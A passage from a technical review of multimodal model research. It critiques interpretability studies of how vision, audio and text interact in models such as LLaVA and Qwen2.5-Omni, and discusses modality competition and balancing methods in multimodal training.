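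The appendix's definition of redundancy also conflicts with the table. The appendix defines redundancy as the smaller of $I(X_V;Y)$ and $I(X_L;Y)$, where $X_V$ is the vision vector and $X_L$ is the language vector. Subtracting this redundancy from the weaker source's information leaves zero, so one of the unique parts must always be zero. In the table, both unique parts are positive in five of six tasks, so the figures must come from another rule. Applying the stated rule would move vision-unique information into the redundant part and raise synergy by the same amount. For the task of choosing a category, synergy would rise from 3.54 to 8.85 bits, or from 11% to 28% of the total.

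The abstract and the conclusion put synergy below 2%, but the table's averages give 1.28 of 22.28 bits, or about 6%, and the share exceeds 2% in every task. The results section gives a looser limit of 15%, which is consistent with the table. Perhaps the 2% figure is a value in bits mislabelled as a percentage.

Because their approximations accumulate, Wu and colleagues advise caution with absolute values, call the four parts operational proxies, and rely on the order of the parts and the shape of the curves. They tested only the LLaVA family, and they suggest that harder questions than GQA's might require more synergy. They also report that the pattern held when they pooled and shortened the vectors in other ways, but an error in the estimator would produce similar curves under all these variations and in both models. Shuffling the targets among the questions and rerunning the procedure would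 test for this, because the true information would then be zero and anything the procedure still reported would be error.

### Blocking the picture from the question

Wu and colleagues also tested their account causally with attention knockout. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, they blocked the path from image to question in all 32 layers and repeated the decomposition. They reasoned that if the model normally converts visual evidence along this path, blocking it should increase three quantities: vision-unique information, because it stays at the image positions; synergy, because the model has to combine the streams later; and the total, because this is less efficient.

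The table gives each value in bits, without and with the block. The last column adds the redundant and language-unique parts to give the total information that the question positions contain about the target.

| Task | Vision-unique | Synergistic | Total | Question positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a relation | 0.72, 0.85 | 0.85, 1.07 | 23.20, 25.20 | 21.63, 23.29 |
| Logic about objects | 0.84, 0.90 | 0.45, 0.49 | 15.45, 16.09 | 14.16, 14.69 |
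| Query an attribute | 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.25 | 29.02, 31.93 | 28.02, 30.67 |
| Compare attributes | 0.08, 0.01 | 0.83, 0.82 | 24.40, 24.24 | 23.49, 23.40 |
| Choose an attribute | 2.33, 2.47 | 1.85, 1.76 | 19.18, 18.77 | 15.00, 14.54 |
| Choose a category | 5.20, 5.43 | 3.50, 3.37 | 30.56, 30.29 | 21.86, 21.49 |

All three predictions hold in only two tasks, logic about objects and choosing a relation. The total rises in three tasks and falls in three. Wu and colleagues explain the exceptions by differences between the tasks. For instance, they argue that high redundancy gives the model other routes when it chooses an attribute or a category. But redundancy makes up only 7% of the total for choosing an attribute. With six tasks in three groups, it is also easy to find an explanation after seeing the results.

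Some of the changes are also no larger than the variation in the measurement. For the task of choosing a category, the paper reports the unblocked model's synergy as 3.30 bits in one table and 3.50 bits in another. This 6% difference is larger than the 4% change produced by the block.

"Trapped" is a misleading word for the rise in vision-unique information. The block leaves the image-token representations unchanged, so no extra information accumulates there. If the target is a fixed label, $I(X_V;Y)$ can't change, yet the reported figures for choosing a relation imply that it rises from 0.87 to 1.00 bits. If the target is the model's own logit, the block changes the target, and the image may predict the new logit better than the old one.

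The last column matters most for directed help. With the block in place, the information at the question positions fell by at most about 3%, and it rose in three tasks. It should have fallen sharply if most of it had come from the picture, because the blocked positions should hold little besides the question. Taken literally, the increases mean that access to the picture made the question positions less informative about relations, logic and attribute queries. Yet in the earlier knockout experiments, closing the same path in just the lower layers made the answer much less probable.

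So although language-unique information can come from the image, this experiment gives no evidence that the measured 82% did. Most of it may reflect the wording of the questions, or the estimator may miss the relevant image content. The experiment may also have blocked the wrong attention path. The appendix describes blocking "image → question" attention while leaving "question → image" attention open, but papers differ on which way such arrows point. If the block stopped image tokens from attending to the question, the causal mask had already done so, and all the differences in the table are noise. The model's accuracy under the block would help settle this, but Wu and colleagues don't report it.

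## Audio and video in one model: two studies that disagree

Two research groups traced sound and pictures through the same network and reached conflicting conclusions about where they enter the text. The network, Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, takes in video with its soundtrack and writes text. Its language model has 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (April 2026), Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues concluded that sound and picture both enter the text in the deep layers, where the picture suppresses the sound. In *From Senses to Decisions* (June 2026), Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues concluded that both pass on their content before those layers. Both groups looked at attention maps and then used attention knockout, so the conflict isn't simply due to one group using a weaker method.

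### Captions for clips with the wrong sound

When a video shows a dog barking, a model can mention the barking without using the soundtrack. A *mismatched pair* prevents this by combining the picture from one scene with the sound from another, so that neither can be guessed from the other. Selvakumar and colleagues built such pairs from AudioCaps, a collection of YouTube videos with five human descriptions of each soundtrack. They generated descriptions of the pictures with GPT-4.1, turned all the descriptions into vectors, and paired pictures with soundtracks so that their descriptions were as dissimilar as possible. They kept the 250 least similar pairs and added 250 unaltered clips for comparison.

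They made their own clips because an existing benchmark, *AVHBench* (2024), did not mislead models enough. On its questions about sounds that the video falsely suggests, accuracy was 75.6% with the video and 73.0% without it, so the video did not lower accuracy overall.

Qwen2.5-Omni was asked to describe the picture and sound in each clip. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, compared these captions with the reference descriptions and scored sound and picture separately. Its sound scores correlated at 0.82 with those of human raters who read the same texts. The average sound score was 60% on matched clips and 23% on mismatched ones.

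Selvakumar and colleagues applied the logit lens at the audio positions to find out whether the network had lost the sound information or failed to use it. They found words such as "drill", "horse" and "keyboard", some of them in Chinese, mostly in the last five layers. The judging model gave these decoded words a score of 61.4% for covering the sounds in the reference descriptions. Two other models showed a similar gap on mismatched clips. Decoded words scored 75.4% and captions 22.1% in MiniCPM-o2.6, compared with 59.9% and 34.1% in VideoLLaMA 2.1.

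The two scores measure different things, though. The judge lowered a caption's score for sounds that weren't there, whereas the score for decoded words measures only how many of the real sounds appear among them. With 250 audio positions, the last five layers alone would produce 1,250 words, which gives many chances for a match. Scoring the same words against a different soundtrack's description would show how much of the 61.4% is due to chance. The gap is probably real, because some of the words are so specific, but it may be much smaller than 38 points.

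### Blocking the video improves the description of the sound

The attention maps suggested that the captions depended on video in the deep layers. Caption tokens put 40 to 50% of their attention on audio in layers 0 to 5 and almost none after that. Their attention to video grew through the middle layers and reached 20 to 40% in layers 15 to 30.

Selvakumar and colleagues then prevented the caption tokens from reading one modality, in nine layers at a time. They asked for only the picture or only the sound, and found roughly these largest changes in the score:

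| Clips and task | Caption can't read audio | Caption can't read video |
|---|---|---|
| Matched, describe the picture | little change | −10% |
| Matched, describe the sound | −10% | −10% |
| Mismatched, describe the picture | little change | −40% |
| Mismatched, describe the sound | −50% | +50% |

On mismatched clips, the largest changes came in the final layers. On matched clips, blocking either modality did little damage because the other often supplied the same content. The bottom row is the main evidence that the picture suppresses the sound. The same block also improved sound descriptions greatly in VideoLLaMA 2.1 and less so in MiniCPM-o2.6.

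Selvakumar and colleagues report that blocking the video brings the sound score close to its level on matched clips. But a 50% relative gain from 23% would reach only about 35%, far below 60%. The score without the block may have been higher than 23% in this experiment, because the 23% came from a prompt that asked for both picture and sound.

A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean that the caption includes more of the real sounds. The judge penalises invented sounds, so a caption that no longer mentions barking can score higher without mentioning any real ones. At least one VideoLLaMA caption did recover the real sound. The clip shows a dog chasing a chicken, with the sound of someone typing. The ordinary caption described barking and scored 0. With the video blocked, the caption mentioned the typing and scored 1, although it also wrongly described the video as showing a person at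 a keyboard. But the prompt had also changed, from one about picture and sound to one about sound only.

Selvakumar and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-Omni's sound descriptions with the predictions of Qwen2.5-VL, which they treat as its base model. At each step, they gave Qwen2.5-VL the silent video, the instruction and the words Qwen2.5-Omni had written so far. For words about sound events, Qwen2.5-VL ranked Qwen2.5-Omni's choice first 66% of the time and second or third another 19% of the time. A model without the soundtrack could therefore predict about 85% of the sound words within its top three guesses.

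But some of these words would be easy to predict without the video. After "the sound of a baby", "crying" is a good guess from the text alone. The figure also covers all 500 clips, and in the matched half the picture is often a reliable guide to the sound. Running Qwen2.5-VL without the video would separate the picture's contribution from that of the preceding words.

*When Vision Speaks for Sound* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger behavioural evidence that models substitute pictures for sound, and extends it to newer models. It tested six models on videos of accidents with edited soundtracks. When the sound was muted, five of the six reported sound that matched the picture in more than 80% of clips. When the sound came from another video, Gemini-3.1-Pro detected the mismatch in only 18.3% of clips, although it judged 93.6% of the originals correctly. A bias towards answering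 "they match" could also explain the swap result, since a model that always gave that answer would score 0% on swapped clips and 100% on originals. Gemini's average over the two conditions is 56%, barely better than guessing. The sounds reported in muted clips are harder to explain unless the models inferred them from the picture.

### Attention sinks at layer 31

Suharitdamrong and colleagues instead asked Qwen2.5-Omni 3B multiple-choice questions. Their main benchmark, AV-SpeakerBench, has four-option questions about who speaks, what they say and what happens at that moment. The model answers with a single letter, which it computes at the last position of the prompt. In most layers, this position attended mostly to text, but its attention to video jumped at layer 31 and stayed high through the final layer.

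The jump came from *attention sinks*, which are tokens that draw a lot of attention without supplying useful content. An attention head must distribute all of its attention even when no token is useful to it, and in trained transformers that attention often goes to the same few tokens. These tokens tend to have extremely large values in a few entries of their representations. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a sink in the system prompt was visible by layer 15. At layer 31, similar tokens appeared in the video, mostly at the first position of a frame. Their representations had much larger norms than those of other tokens and peaked in the same three entries as the system prompt sink.

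To test whether the answer needed anything from the video or audio this late, Suharitdamrong and colleagues blocked attention in layers 31 to 35:

| Blocked in layers 31–35 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.24% |
| Last position reading video | 42.24% |
| All text positions reading video | 42.31% |
| All text positions reading video or audio | 42.52% |

They conclude that no audiovisual information flows through these layers. The experiment supports a slightly weaker claim, that the model doesn't need this flow to choose the letter. Audiovisual information could still reach the text positions there but duplicate what they already contain, or matter only for some other task.

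Not all attention to the clip goes to sinks, either. *OmniDrop* (2026) reports that, after enough layers, text attention in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B and 7B concentrates on the parts of a clip that contain the answer. Sinks at the start of frames are spread throughout the video, so they wouldn't explain this concentration.

In *Probing Cross-modal Information Hubs in Audio-Visual LLMs*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) use the term "sink" more loosely and find that sinks do carry content from the other modality. They chose clips for which the model gave the same answer with both inputs as with the sound alone, but a different one with the video alone. They then silenced the sound and replaced the representations at video positions with those from the normal run. The video was the same in both runs, so any recovery of the original answer had to come from sound content that had reached those positions.

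In the 3B model, restoring all 1,440 video positions raised the probability of the original answer by 7.8 percentage points. Restoring 605 sinks raised it by 7.0 points, compared with 4.1 for 605 random positions. But Jung and colleagues defined sinks as the tokens that most often had unusually large values in certain entries, counted over all layers. Their sets contained 243 to 605 video tokens, whereas the spike at layer 31 came from a sparse set. Jung and colleagues also restored the representations in every layer. A token on their list can therefore pass on audio content in the middle layers even if reading it at layer 31 adds nothing.

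### From the clip to the question, then to the answer

Suharitdamrong and colleagues next used knockout, seven layers at a time, to trace the route to the answer. They took eight kinds of task from AV-SpeakerBench, with 2,081 questions in all (the printed total of 2,281 is an addition error), and kept only those the model answered correctly.

Stopping the last position from attending to the clip had almost no effect in any layer range. The probability of the answer fell when the question tokens could not attend to the clip in the middle layers, and when the last position could not attend to the question in the late layers. Knockout experiments on LLaVA had shown the same route for pictures. Within the question, content from the clip collected at the letter of the correct option. Some came directly from the audio and video tokens, and in four of the five task groups some also came through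 the wording of the question.

How much each modality mattered depended on the task. The model relied mainly on the video to answer visual questions. For speech recognition and speaker detection, it relied on both modalities, and the exchange between audio and video tokens also mattered. The general pattern was the same at other frame rates, on a second benchmark, in the 7B version of the model, and in two versions of Video-SALMONN2 Plus.

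Some of the effects were small. In speech recognition, blocking the question's access to the video lowered the answer's probability by only about 10%, compared with about 60% for pictures in LLaVA. Lucky guesses are probably part of the reason. If the model knew some answers and guessed the rest at random from four options, its 42.24% accuracy would mean it knew about 23%. Almost half of its correct answers would then be guesses, which may depend very little on the clip.

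### Does video help audio, or does it just come first?

When Suharitdamrong and colleagues blocked each direction separately, the video-to-audio direction accounted for most of the effect in speech recognition and speaker detection. The order of the tokens could also produce this result, as it could in the brain-scan experiment with Qwen3-Omni, so the result may not mean that video helps audio more than audio helps video.

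The model divides each clip into short time windows and puts the video tokens of each window before its audio tokens:

$$V_1,\;A_1,\;V_2,\;A_2,\;V_3,\;A_3,\ldots$$

Because of the causal mask, the audio tokens in $A_3$ can read $V_1$, $V_2$ and $V_3$, but the video tokens in $V_3$ can read only $A_1$ and $A_2$. A clip with ten windows therefore has 55 pairs of receiving and source windows for video → audio, and 45 for audio → video. The ten missing pairs are the simultaneous ones, which probably matter a lot for matching a voice to a moving mouth. Suharitdamrong and colleagues suggest that their absence explains the weaker audio → video effect.

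One could check this by also preventing audio tokens from reading the video in their own window. Both directions would then have 45 combinations, all from earlier windows to later ones. If video → audio still had the larger effect, order couldn't be the whole explanation. Reversing the order in each window would also test this, but the model would need further training to adapt.

The amount of blocked input also differs. In Jung and colleagues' clips, the 3B model had 1,440 video tokens but only 249 audio tokens. In their patching results, which direction is stronger depends on the measure. Restoring video positions after silencing the sound (audio → video) raised the probability of the original answer by 7.8 points and lowered that of the wrong answer by 3.5. Restoring audio positions after removing the video (video → audio) raised the first by only 2.4 points but lowered the second by 8.9.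 The two directions also used different clips.

Even with the order controlled, a larger effect on the answer wouldn't show that video improves the processing of speech. One speech recognition question asks what a man says just before he puts on a red jacket, so the network has to find the right moment. Audio tokens that contain information from the video might only mark which words came before the jacket, without making the words clearer. Comparing these questions with questions about the same speech that don't mention anything visible would help distinguish the two explanations.

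### Separate pictures and recordings

The route changes when the prompt contains several unrelated items. Suharitdamrong and colleagues used matching tasks from the AV-Odyssey benchmark, such as choosing which of four pictured instruments is heard in a recording. In 77% of the 1,304 prompts, the four candidates came first, followed by the question, the reference item (the recording in this example) and the answer options.

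In prompts with this order, content reached the last position by two parallel paths. One ran from the candidates and the question through the tokens of the reference item. The other ran from the candidates through the option letters. Blocking the letters of the wrong options made the right answer more probable, so the options were competing.

The reference item thus collected the content, as the question did for videos. Suharitdamrong and colleagues think this is because it comes late enough in the prompt to attend to all the relevant content. The causal mask makes at least part of this unavoidable, since the question comes before the recording and so cannot attend to it. If their explanation is right, the question should again collect the content in the 124 prompts where the order is reference, candidates, question.

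### Discarding tokens after they have passed on their content

Suharitdamrong and colleagues also extended the deletion test from LLaVA to sound and video. They deleted the audio and video tokens after layer 26, and the question's wording, but not its options, after layer 29. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Omni 3B:

| | All tokens kept | Tokens discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 50.25% | 49.75% |
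| Visual recognition | 46.58% | 46.59% |
| Visual counting | 43.90% | 42.93% |
| Speech counting | 26.39% | 26.04% |
| WorldSense, 26 kinds of question | 45.75% | 46.23% |
| Time to process the prompt | 2,289 ms | 2,089 ms |

The model answered five more of the 1,047 WorldSense questions correctly and one fewer of the 201 speech recognition questions, so neither change means much. The speech counting result is uninformative because the model was already close to the guessing rate of 25%. The overall pattern is still good evidence that multiple-choice answers don't depend on access to the clip after layer 26. Processing time fell by only 9%, because all the tokens still pass through three quarters of the layers. *OmniDrop* instead removes tokens layer by layer, keeping those most relevant to the query.

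### What could explain the clash

Blocking a nine-layer window centred on layer 31 closes off layers 27 to 35. In Selvakumar and colleagues' experiment, blocks in this region caused the largest changes in the captions. In Suharitdamrong and colleagues' experiment, the same layers could do without the clip altogether. But the two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Selvakumar and colleagues | Suharitdamrong and colleagues |
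|---|---|---|
| Output | caption | one letter |
| Clips | matched and mismatched | natural |
| Cases analysed by knockout | all | correct answers only |
| Measure | another model's score | probability of the answer |
| Positions blocked from reading the clip | caption tokens | question tokens, last position |

Suharitdamrong and colleagues suggest that the apparent integration in deep layers may reflect attention to sinks, though they allow that captions may use a different route. But sinks can't explain most of the attention maps, because attention from the captions to the video was already high in layers 15 to 30, and they found no video sinks as late as layer 30. Sinks also can't easily explain why blocking the video changed what the captions said about the sound.

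Blocking sinks could affect a caption because any knockout increases a token's remaining attention weights, which here include those on audio. The sound descriptions might then have improved partly because attention to audio increased, and not only because interfering video was removed. Blocking the sinks alone would test this.

Output length most likely explains the disagreement. A multiple-choice question lists the possible answers, so its tokens can collect the relevant evidence before the model has to answer. An instruction such as "describe what you hear" names nothing in the clip and has only a few tokens to store details in, so a caption token that is about to name a second or third sound may well have to read from the clip again. *Instruction Anchor*, an earlier study, seems to contradict this for pictures, because blocking the direct path from picture to caption had no effect. But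 the block covered only layers 14 to 16, so caption tokens could still have read from the picture in later layers.

So caption tokens may attend to the clip in late layers even though some of its content enters earlier. Selvakumar and colleagues never blocked the prompt tokens from attending to the clip. When they blocked the caption tokens from attending to the audio, the sound score fell by about half at most. Some of the remaining content may have come through the prompt, as it does in the multiple-choice tasks, or through layers outside the blocked range.

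The choice of cases also matters for the claim about suppression. When the picture overrides the sound, the model will often answer a question about the sound incorrectly. Suharitdamrong and colleagues left wrong answers out of their knockout experiments, so they had little chance of seeing suppression there. Suppression is rarer still in natural clips. Leaving out wrong answers doesn't explain why the model didn't need late access to the clip, though, because the tests that blocked layers 31 to 35 or discarded tokens included wrong answers.

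Sudheer, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs*, combined mismatched clips with one-word answers, a combination neither of the two studies used. They asked VideoLLaMA 2 whether sound and picture matched and, using the logit lens, found that the model's most probable answer stopped changing after about layer 25.5. They also silenced attention heads one by one and found 21, all in layers 15 to 18, that seemed to help resolve the conflict. They conclude that the model detects the conflict in these layers but later settles on a preferred answer, though they acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

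These results do little to settle the dispute. The model was right only 51.7% of the time on the matching task, so it's doubtful that there was a successful comparison to trace. Sudheer and colleagues tested each head on 100 clips and counted a change of even one percentage point, or a single clip, as an effect. They also measured how often the output wasn't exactly "Yes" or "No", so the 21 heads may help the model follow the required format rather than compare sound with picture.

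### An experiment that would decide

No study so far has run both tasks on the same clips. Selvakumar and colleagues' 250 mismatched clips would be suitable, because people have already described two soundtracks for each. One description, $c$, fits the sound that the clip now has. The other, $c'$, fits the sound that originally came with the picture. For the caption task, one could insert each description as the model's answer and compute

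$$D=\frac{\log P(c)}{|c|}-\frac{\log P(c')}{|c'|},$$

where $|c|$ is the number of tokens in $c$. A positive $D$ means that the model favours the real sound. For the multiple-choice task, the same two descriptions would be among four options, and $D$ would be the difference between the log-probabilities of their letters. This puts both tasks on similar measures and makes the judging model unnecessary. All clips would stay in the analysis, including those that the model gets wrong.

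One would then block the answer from reading the video in layers 27 to 35. The competing explanations predict different results:

| | Captions | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| The picture suppresses the sound late in any task | $D$ rises | $D$ rises |
| Late attention to video only reaches sinks | no change | no change |
| Only longer answers go back to the clip | $D$ rises | no change |

Comparing the two terms of $D$ separately would show whether the real sound became more probable or the false one became less probable. Further runs should block only the sinks, then an equal number of random video tokens, and then the prompt's access to the video as well. Repeating the blocks in the middle layers would show how much video content reaches captions through the prompt. Computing $D$ separately for the beginning and end of each description would also be useful, because late reading should matter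 more for later words if the prompt can't store enough detail.

A much easier version of the experiment would be to discard all audio and video tokens after layer 26 and ask the model for ordinary captions. If the captions remained as accurate as before, that would be strong evidence against Selvakumar and colleagues' account of the deep layers.

Neither version measures how much audio helps video or video helps audio, since $D$ depends only on the output. One could measure video's effect on audio by blocking video → audio and using the logit lens at the audio positions, as Selvakumar and colleagues did with the path open. Video would be helping the audio stream if blocking it made the decoded words cover fewer of the real sounds in matched clips, and harming it if blocking made them cover more of the real sounds in mismatched clips. Blocking only the video from the same time window, and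 then only the video from earlier windows, would show how much either effect depends on token order.

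## How training decides which modality gets used

Knockout, patching and input ablation show which modalities a trained network learned to use, and these may not be the most useful ones. In *MILES*, Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout (2025) trained networks to recognise digits from handwritten images and recordings of spoken digits. An image network trained alone got 99.0% of test cases right, and an audio network trained alone got 88.9%. When they trained the two encoders together, the audio encoder did about as well as it had alone, but the image encoder did much worse than it had alone, and the joint prediction relied more on the audio. Removing the images from that network would probably reduce its accuracy only slightly, even though the images are the better source.

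A network's reliance on a modality is therefore not the same as the value of training with it. Reliance compares one trained network with and without $A$ in its input, whereas the value of training with $A$ compares two networks:

$$P_{AB}(x_A,x_B)-P_{B}(x_B),$$

where the subscripts show which modalities each network had in training. Reliance can be the larger of the two, as it was for the sound in the brain-scan experiment with Qwen3-Omni. Both can also be low for a useful modality, as in the digit example, if the network never learns to use it properly.

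### What each stream gains from the other

Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, proposed that a network comes to rely on the modality it learns from fastest and then largely stops learning from the other. They called such learning *greedy*. Their network has one convolutional stream per modality, with exchange modules between the streams at several depths. Each module averages every feature map into a single number, which gives one vector per stream, $h_0$ and $h_1$. From both vectors it computes a multiplier between 0 and 2 for each map:

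$$w_0,w_1=g([h_0,h_1]),\qquad \tilde F_0=2\sigma(w_0)\odot F_0,\qquad \tilde F_1=2\sigma(w_1)\odot F_1,$$

where $F_0$ and $F_1$ are the maps. One modality can thus strengthen or weaken the other stream's maps, but it can't add new ones. Each stream makes its own prediction, and the network averages the two. Training minimises the sum of the two streams' losses.

To measure what stream 0 gains, Wu and colleagues replaced $h_1$ in its exchange modules with the average over the training data, so that the stream received nothing specific to the current example. If $q_0$ is the stream's accuracy with the path open and $q_0'$ its accuracy with the path cut, the *conditional utilization rate* is

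$$u_{1\to 0}=\frac{q_0-q_0'}{q_0}.$$

This rate is directed help, as defined at the start, divided by the stream's accuracy. Suppose a network recognises hand gestures from colour video and depth video. With the paths open, each stream is right 80% of the time. Cutting the paths lowers the colour stream to 30% and the depth stream to 79%. The rates are 50/80 ≈ 0.63 for depth → colour and 1/80 ≈ 0.01 for colour → depth. Wu and colleagues report these rates for one of their gesture networks.

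They conclude that this network almost completely ignores colour. But overlap between colour and depth could also produce the rate of 0.01, and the rate of 0.63 may be partly due to copying or the unfamiliar constant input.

The rates require a finished network, so Wu and colleagues also needed a measure that they could follow during training. For a set of weights $\theta$ with gradient $G_i$ at step $i$, they computed the size of the update relative to the weights, $\mu(\theta;i)=\lVert G_i\rVert^2/\lVert\theta_i\rVert^2$. The *conditional learning speed* is

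$$s_{1\to 0}=\log\frac{\sum_i\mu(\theta_0';i)}{\sum_i\mu(\theta_0;i)},$$

where $\theta_0$ are the weights of stream 0 and $\theta_0'$ those of the exchange modules that bring modality 1 into it. If $s_{1\to0}$ exceeds $s_{0\to1}$, the network is learning faster from modality 1.

They trained 167 networks on three tasks, with many learning rates and random starting points. When networks were given two copies of the same input for comparison, the difference between the two utilization rates averaged about zero, so the copy a network favoured was random. With different modalities, the average difference was about 0.3 for coloured digits, 0.1 for objects seen from the front and back, and 0.4 for gestures. The learning speeds had similar distributions. That fits the hypothesis, but a path whose weights change a lot in training will tend to matter afterwards, whether or not speed is the cause.

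Changing the speeds is a better test. After one ordinary epoch, Wu and colleagues checked the difference in learning speed and, whenever it was too large, took five rebalancing steps. To speed up learning from modality 0, they fixed stream 0's multipliers at their recent averages, so that the stream had to predict from its own input, while stream 1 continued to receive information from it. In a simpler variant, they chose at random between ordinary steps and rebalancing steps for either modality. The accuracies, averaged over three runs, were:

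| | Coloured digits | Objects | Gestures | Gestures, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single modality | 99.14 | 89.34 | 77.59 | 78.98 |
| Both, ordinary training | 45.26 | 90.09 | 79.81 | 83.20 |
| Both, random rebalancing | 74.07 | 91.36 | 79.88 | 82.64 |
| Both, guided by speed | 91.01 | 91.37 | 80.22 | 83.82 |

The collapse on coloured digits is somewhat artificial. Each example combines a grey digit with a coloured one. The colour almost determines the answer in the training data but is a poor clue in the test data, so any network that relied on colour would fail. Averaging the two streams' predictions lowers accuracy further. In the network trained with guided rebalancing, the grey stream alone scored 99.16%, so most of the remaining gap came from averaging in the coloured stream's prediction. Wu and colleagues don't give the grey stream's accuracy after ordinary training,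 so it isn't clear how much of the collapse came from that stream failing to learn.

On the other tasks, ordinary joint training beat the best single modality despite the imbalance. Guided and random rebalancing each added 1.3 points for objects. For gestures, guided rebalancing gained 0.41 and 0.62 points, or about two and three of the 482 test clips. More equal use of the modalities did not by itself improve predictions. Random rebalancing brought the gesture networks closer to balance than guided rebalancing did, with an average difference of 0.1 rather than 0.3, but their accuracy was lower.

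### Why an encoder stays undertrained

In joint training, encoders learn from a shared error. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) shows the effect on a prediction that adds a text part and a visual part, $\hat y=w_t^\top h_t+w_v^\top h_v$. With squared error, the gradients of both encoders contain the factor $\hat y-y$. If the target is 1 and the text part already supplies 0.9 while the visual part supplies nothing, the visual encoder receives only a tenth of the correction it would receive without the text, however much it still has to learn.

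*Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gave this kind of contest its name and proved that it occurs in a simplified setting. In that setting, every class has one characteristic feature in each modality. The feature is clear in most examples, but in a small fraction $\mu_r$ of them, modality $r$ doesn't contain enough information to identify the class. Each modality has its own one-layer encoder, and the network adds the encoders' outputs. Training uses gradient descent, starting from small random weights.

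The proof follows how well the best-matching neuron in encoder $r$ detects the feature of class $j$. Early in training, this match $\Gamma_{j,r}$ grows approximately as

$$\Gamma_{j,r}^{(t+1)}\approx\Gamma_{j,r}^{(t)}+\eta A_r\big(\Gamma_{j,r}^{(t)}\big)^{q-1},\qquad q\ge 3,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A_r$ a factor of moderate size. Larger matches therefore grow disproportionately faster. For example, with $q=3$, equal factors and small steps, suppose sound starts at 0.012 and picture at 0.010. When sound reaches 1, picture has only reached about 0.06, so a lead of 20% has become a factor of almost 18. By then sound can classify the training examples, the shared error shrinks, and the picture encoder hardly learns that class at all.

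Each class has its own contest, so sound may win for some classes and picture for others. The modality with the clearer feature is more likely to win, but the random starting weights can give the win to the weaker one. If modality $r$ wins with probability $p_r$, the joint network's test error is close to

$$p_1\mu_1+p_2\mu_2 .$$

With $\mu_1=2\%$, $\mu_2=6\%$ and winning probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the error is 3.2%. A network trained only on the first modality would have an error of about 2%. If whether an example is unclear in one modality is independent of whether it is unclear in the other, only 0.12% of examples are unclear in both, so an ideal joint network could do far better than either of these networks.

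Huang and colleagues overstate one part of their result. They prove that a losing encoder has a test error of at least $1/K$ for $K$ classes and call this almost random guessing, but random guessing has an error of $1-1/K$. With 40 classes, their lower bound is 2.5%, while guessing has an error of 97.5%.

The theory also makes two strong assumptions: the streams exchange no information before the end of the network, and the activation function's slope shrinks to zero for small inputs. With an ordinary ReLU, whose slope is constant for positive inputs, the growth above would not depend on $\Gamma$ and a small lead would not widen in this way, although deeper networks can amplify differences in other ways. Huang and colleagues also exclude pre-trained encoders, so the proof doesn't cover most current multimodal language models. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal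 Fusion* (2025) extends the analysis to the effects of training before the modalities are combined, again with a simplified model of the data.

In an experiment closer to practice, Huang and colleagues trained a network to classify items from images and text, then froze its encoders and tested each one separately. Both did worse than encoders trained on one modality from the start. For classes such as "fabric" and "business", the image encoder's accuracy fell to zero. Testing encoders separately matters because a drop in joint accuracy alone doesn't show that an encoder learned poorly.

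Recent papers still report such drops. In *SiMO* (2026), a jointly trained object detector did worse than one that used only LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. The paper attributes this to differences in how efficiently the modalities carry information about the task, and considers competition largely inevitable in ordinary joint training. *Balance-aware Sequence Sampling Makes Multi-modal Learning Better* (2025) reports that text alone clearly beat most simple ways of combining text with images on the Twitter2015 dataset. The images may have held back the text encoder, or the network may have learned to rely on images that were poor evidence.

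### Is balance the right goal?

Newer methods have replaced Wu and colleagues' algorithm, but many keep the idea of slowing the dominant modality. Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout also kept the name of the utilization rate, though they changed its meaning. If $M_{AB}$ is the accuracy of the joint prediction and $M_A$ and $M_B$ are the accuracies of classifiers on the two encoders, their rates are

$$u_A=\frac{M_{AB}-M_B}{M_{AB}},\qquad u_B=\frac{M_{AB}-M_A}{M_{AB}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad u_A-u_B=\frac{M_A-M_B}{M_{AB}} .$$

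The encoders exchange nothing before the joint prediction, so these rates don't measure how much one modality helps the other. The method essentially compares the two encoders after each epoch and lowers the learning rate of the more accurate one if the gap is too large. Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout report better results than seven other methods on four datasets. *AIM* (2025) reports that all the balancing methods it compared beat plain joint training on every dataset, and that its own method raised accuracy by 13.85% on CREMA-D, a set of clips of actors expressing emotions.

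But modalities often differ in how much they can contribute. On the film-genre data that Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout used, text alone scored 64.4 and images alone 38.9, so a network that used both equally would waste much of the information in the text. *BalanceBenchmark* (2025) varied the settings of several methods and measured imbalance with Shapley values. Reducing a large imbalance improved performance, but performance fell again as the modalities approached complete balance.

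Xu, Kou and colleagues (2025), in *Contribution-Guided Asymmetric Learning for Robust Multimodal Fusion under Imbalance and Noise*, go further and argue against suppressing a strong modality. They give larger updates to modalities that contribute a lot and still have room to improve. Their contribution score is the average of

$$\log p(y\mid\text{all modalities})-\log p(y\mid\text{all except }m),$$

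where $y$ is the right answer and the second probability comes from a separate network trained without modality $m$. This is the value of training with $m$, measured in log-probability. Xu and colleagues report 79.30% on CREMA-D, better than the best earlier method in their comparison. Since slowing the stronger modality and strengthening it can both improve results, imbalance is unlikely to be the whole problem.

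Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *MSCR*, point out that a balanced network may still miss what only the combination of modalities reveals. They build on MCR, a method in which each encoder learns to increase its own influence on the joint prediction and reduce the other's. To encourage synergy, they add the loss

$$\max(0,\;m+\ell_{\text{joint}}-\ell_{\text{ref}}),$$

which demands that the joint prediction beat the average of the single-modality predictions by a margin $m$. They report consistent gains over MCR on five benchmarks, including on examples that the single-modality predictors got wrong. However, beating that average doesn't require synergy. If sound gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the picture gives it 0.5, the average is 0.7, and a network that simply ignores the picture does better. The examples that both predictors get wrong are stronger evidence, but two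 weak and independent hints can also add up to a correct answer.

### Help from a modality that is absent at test time

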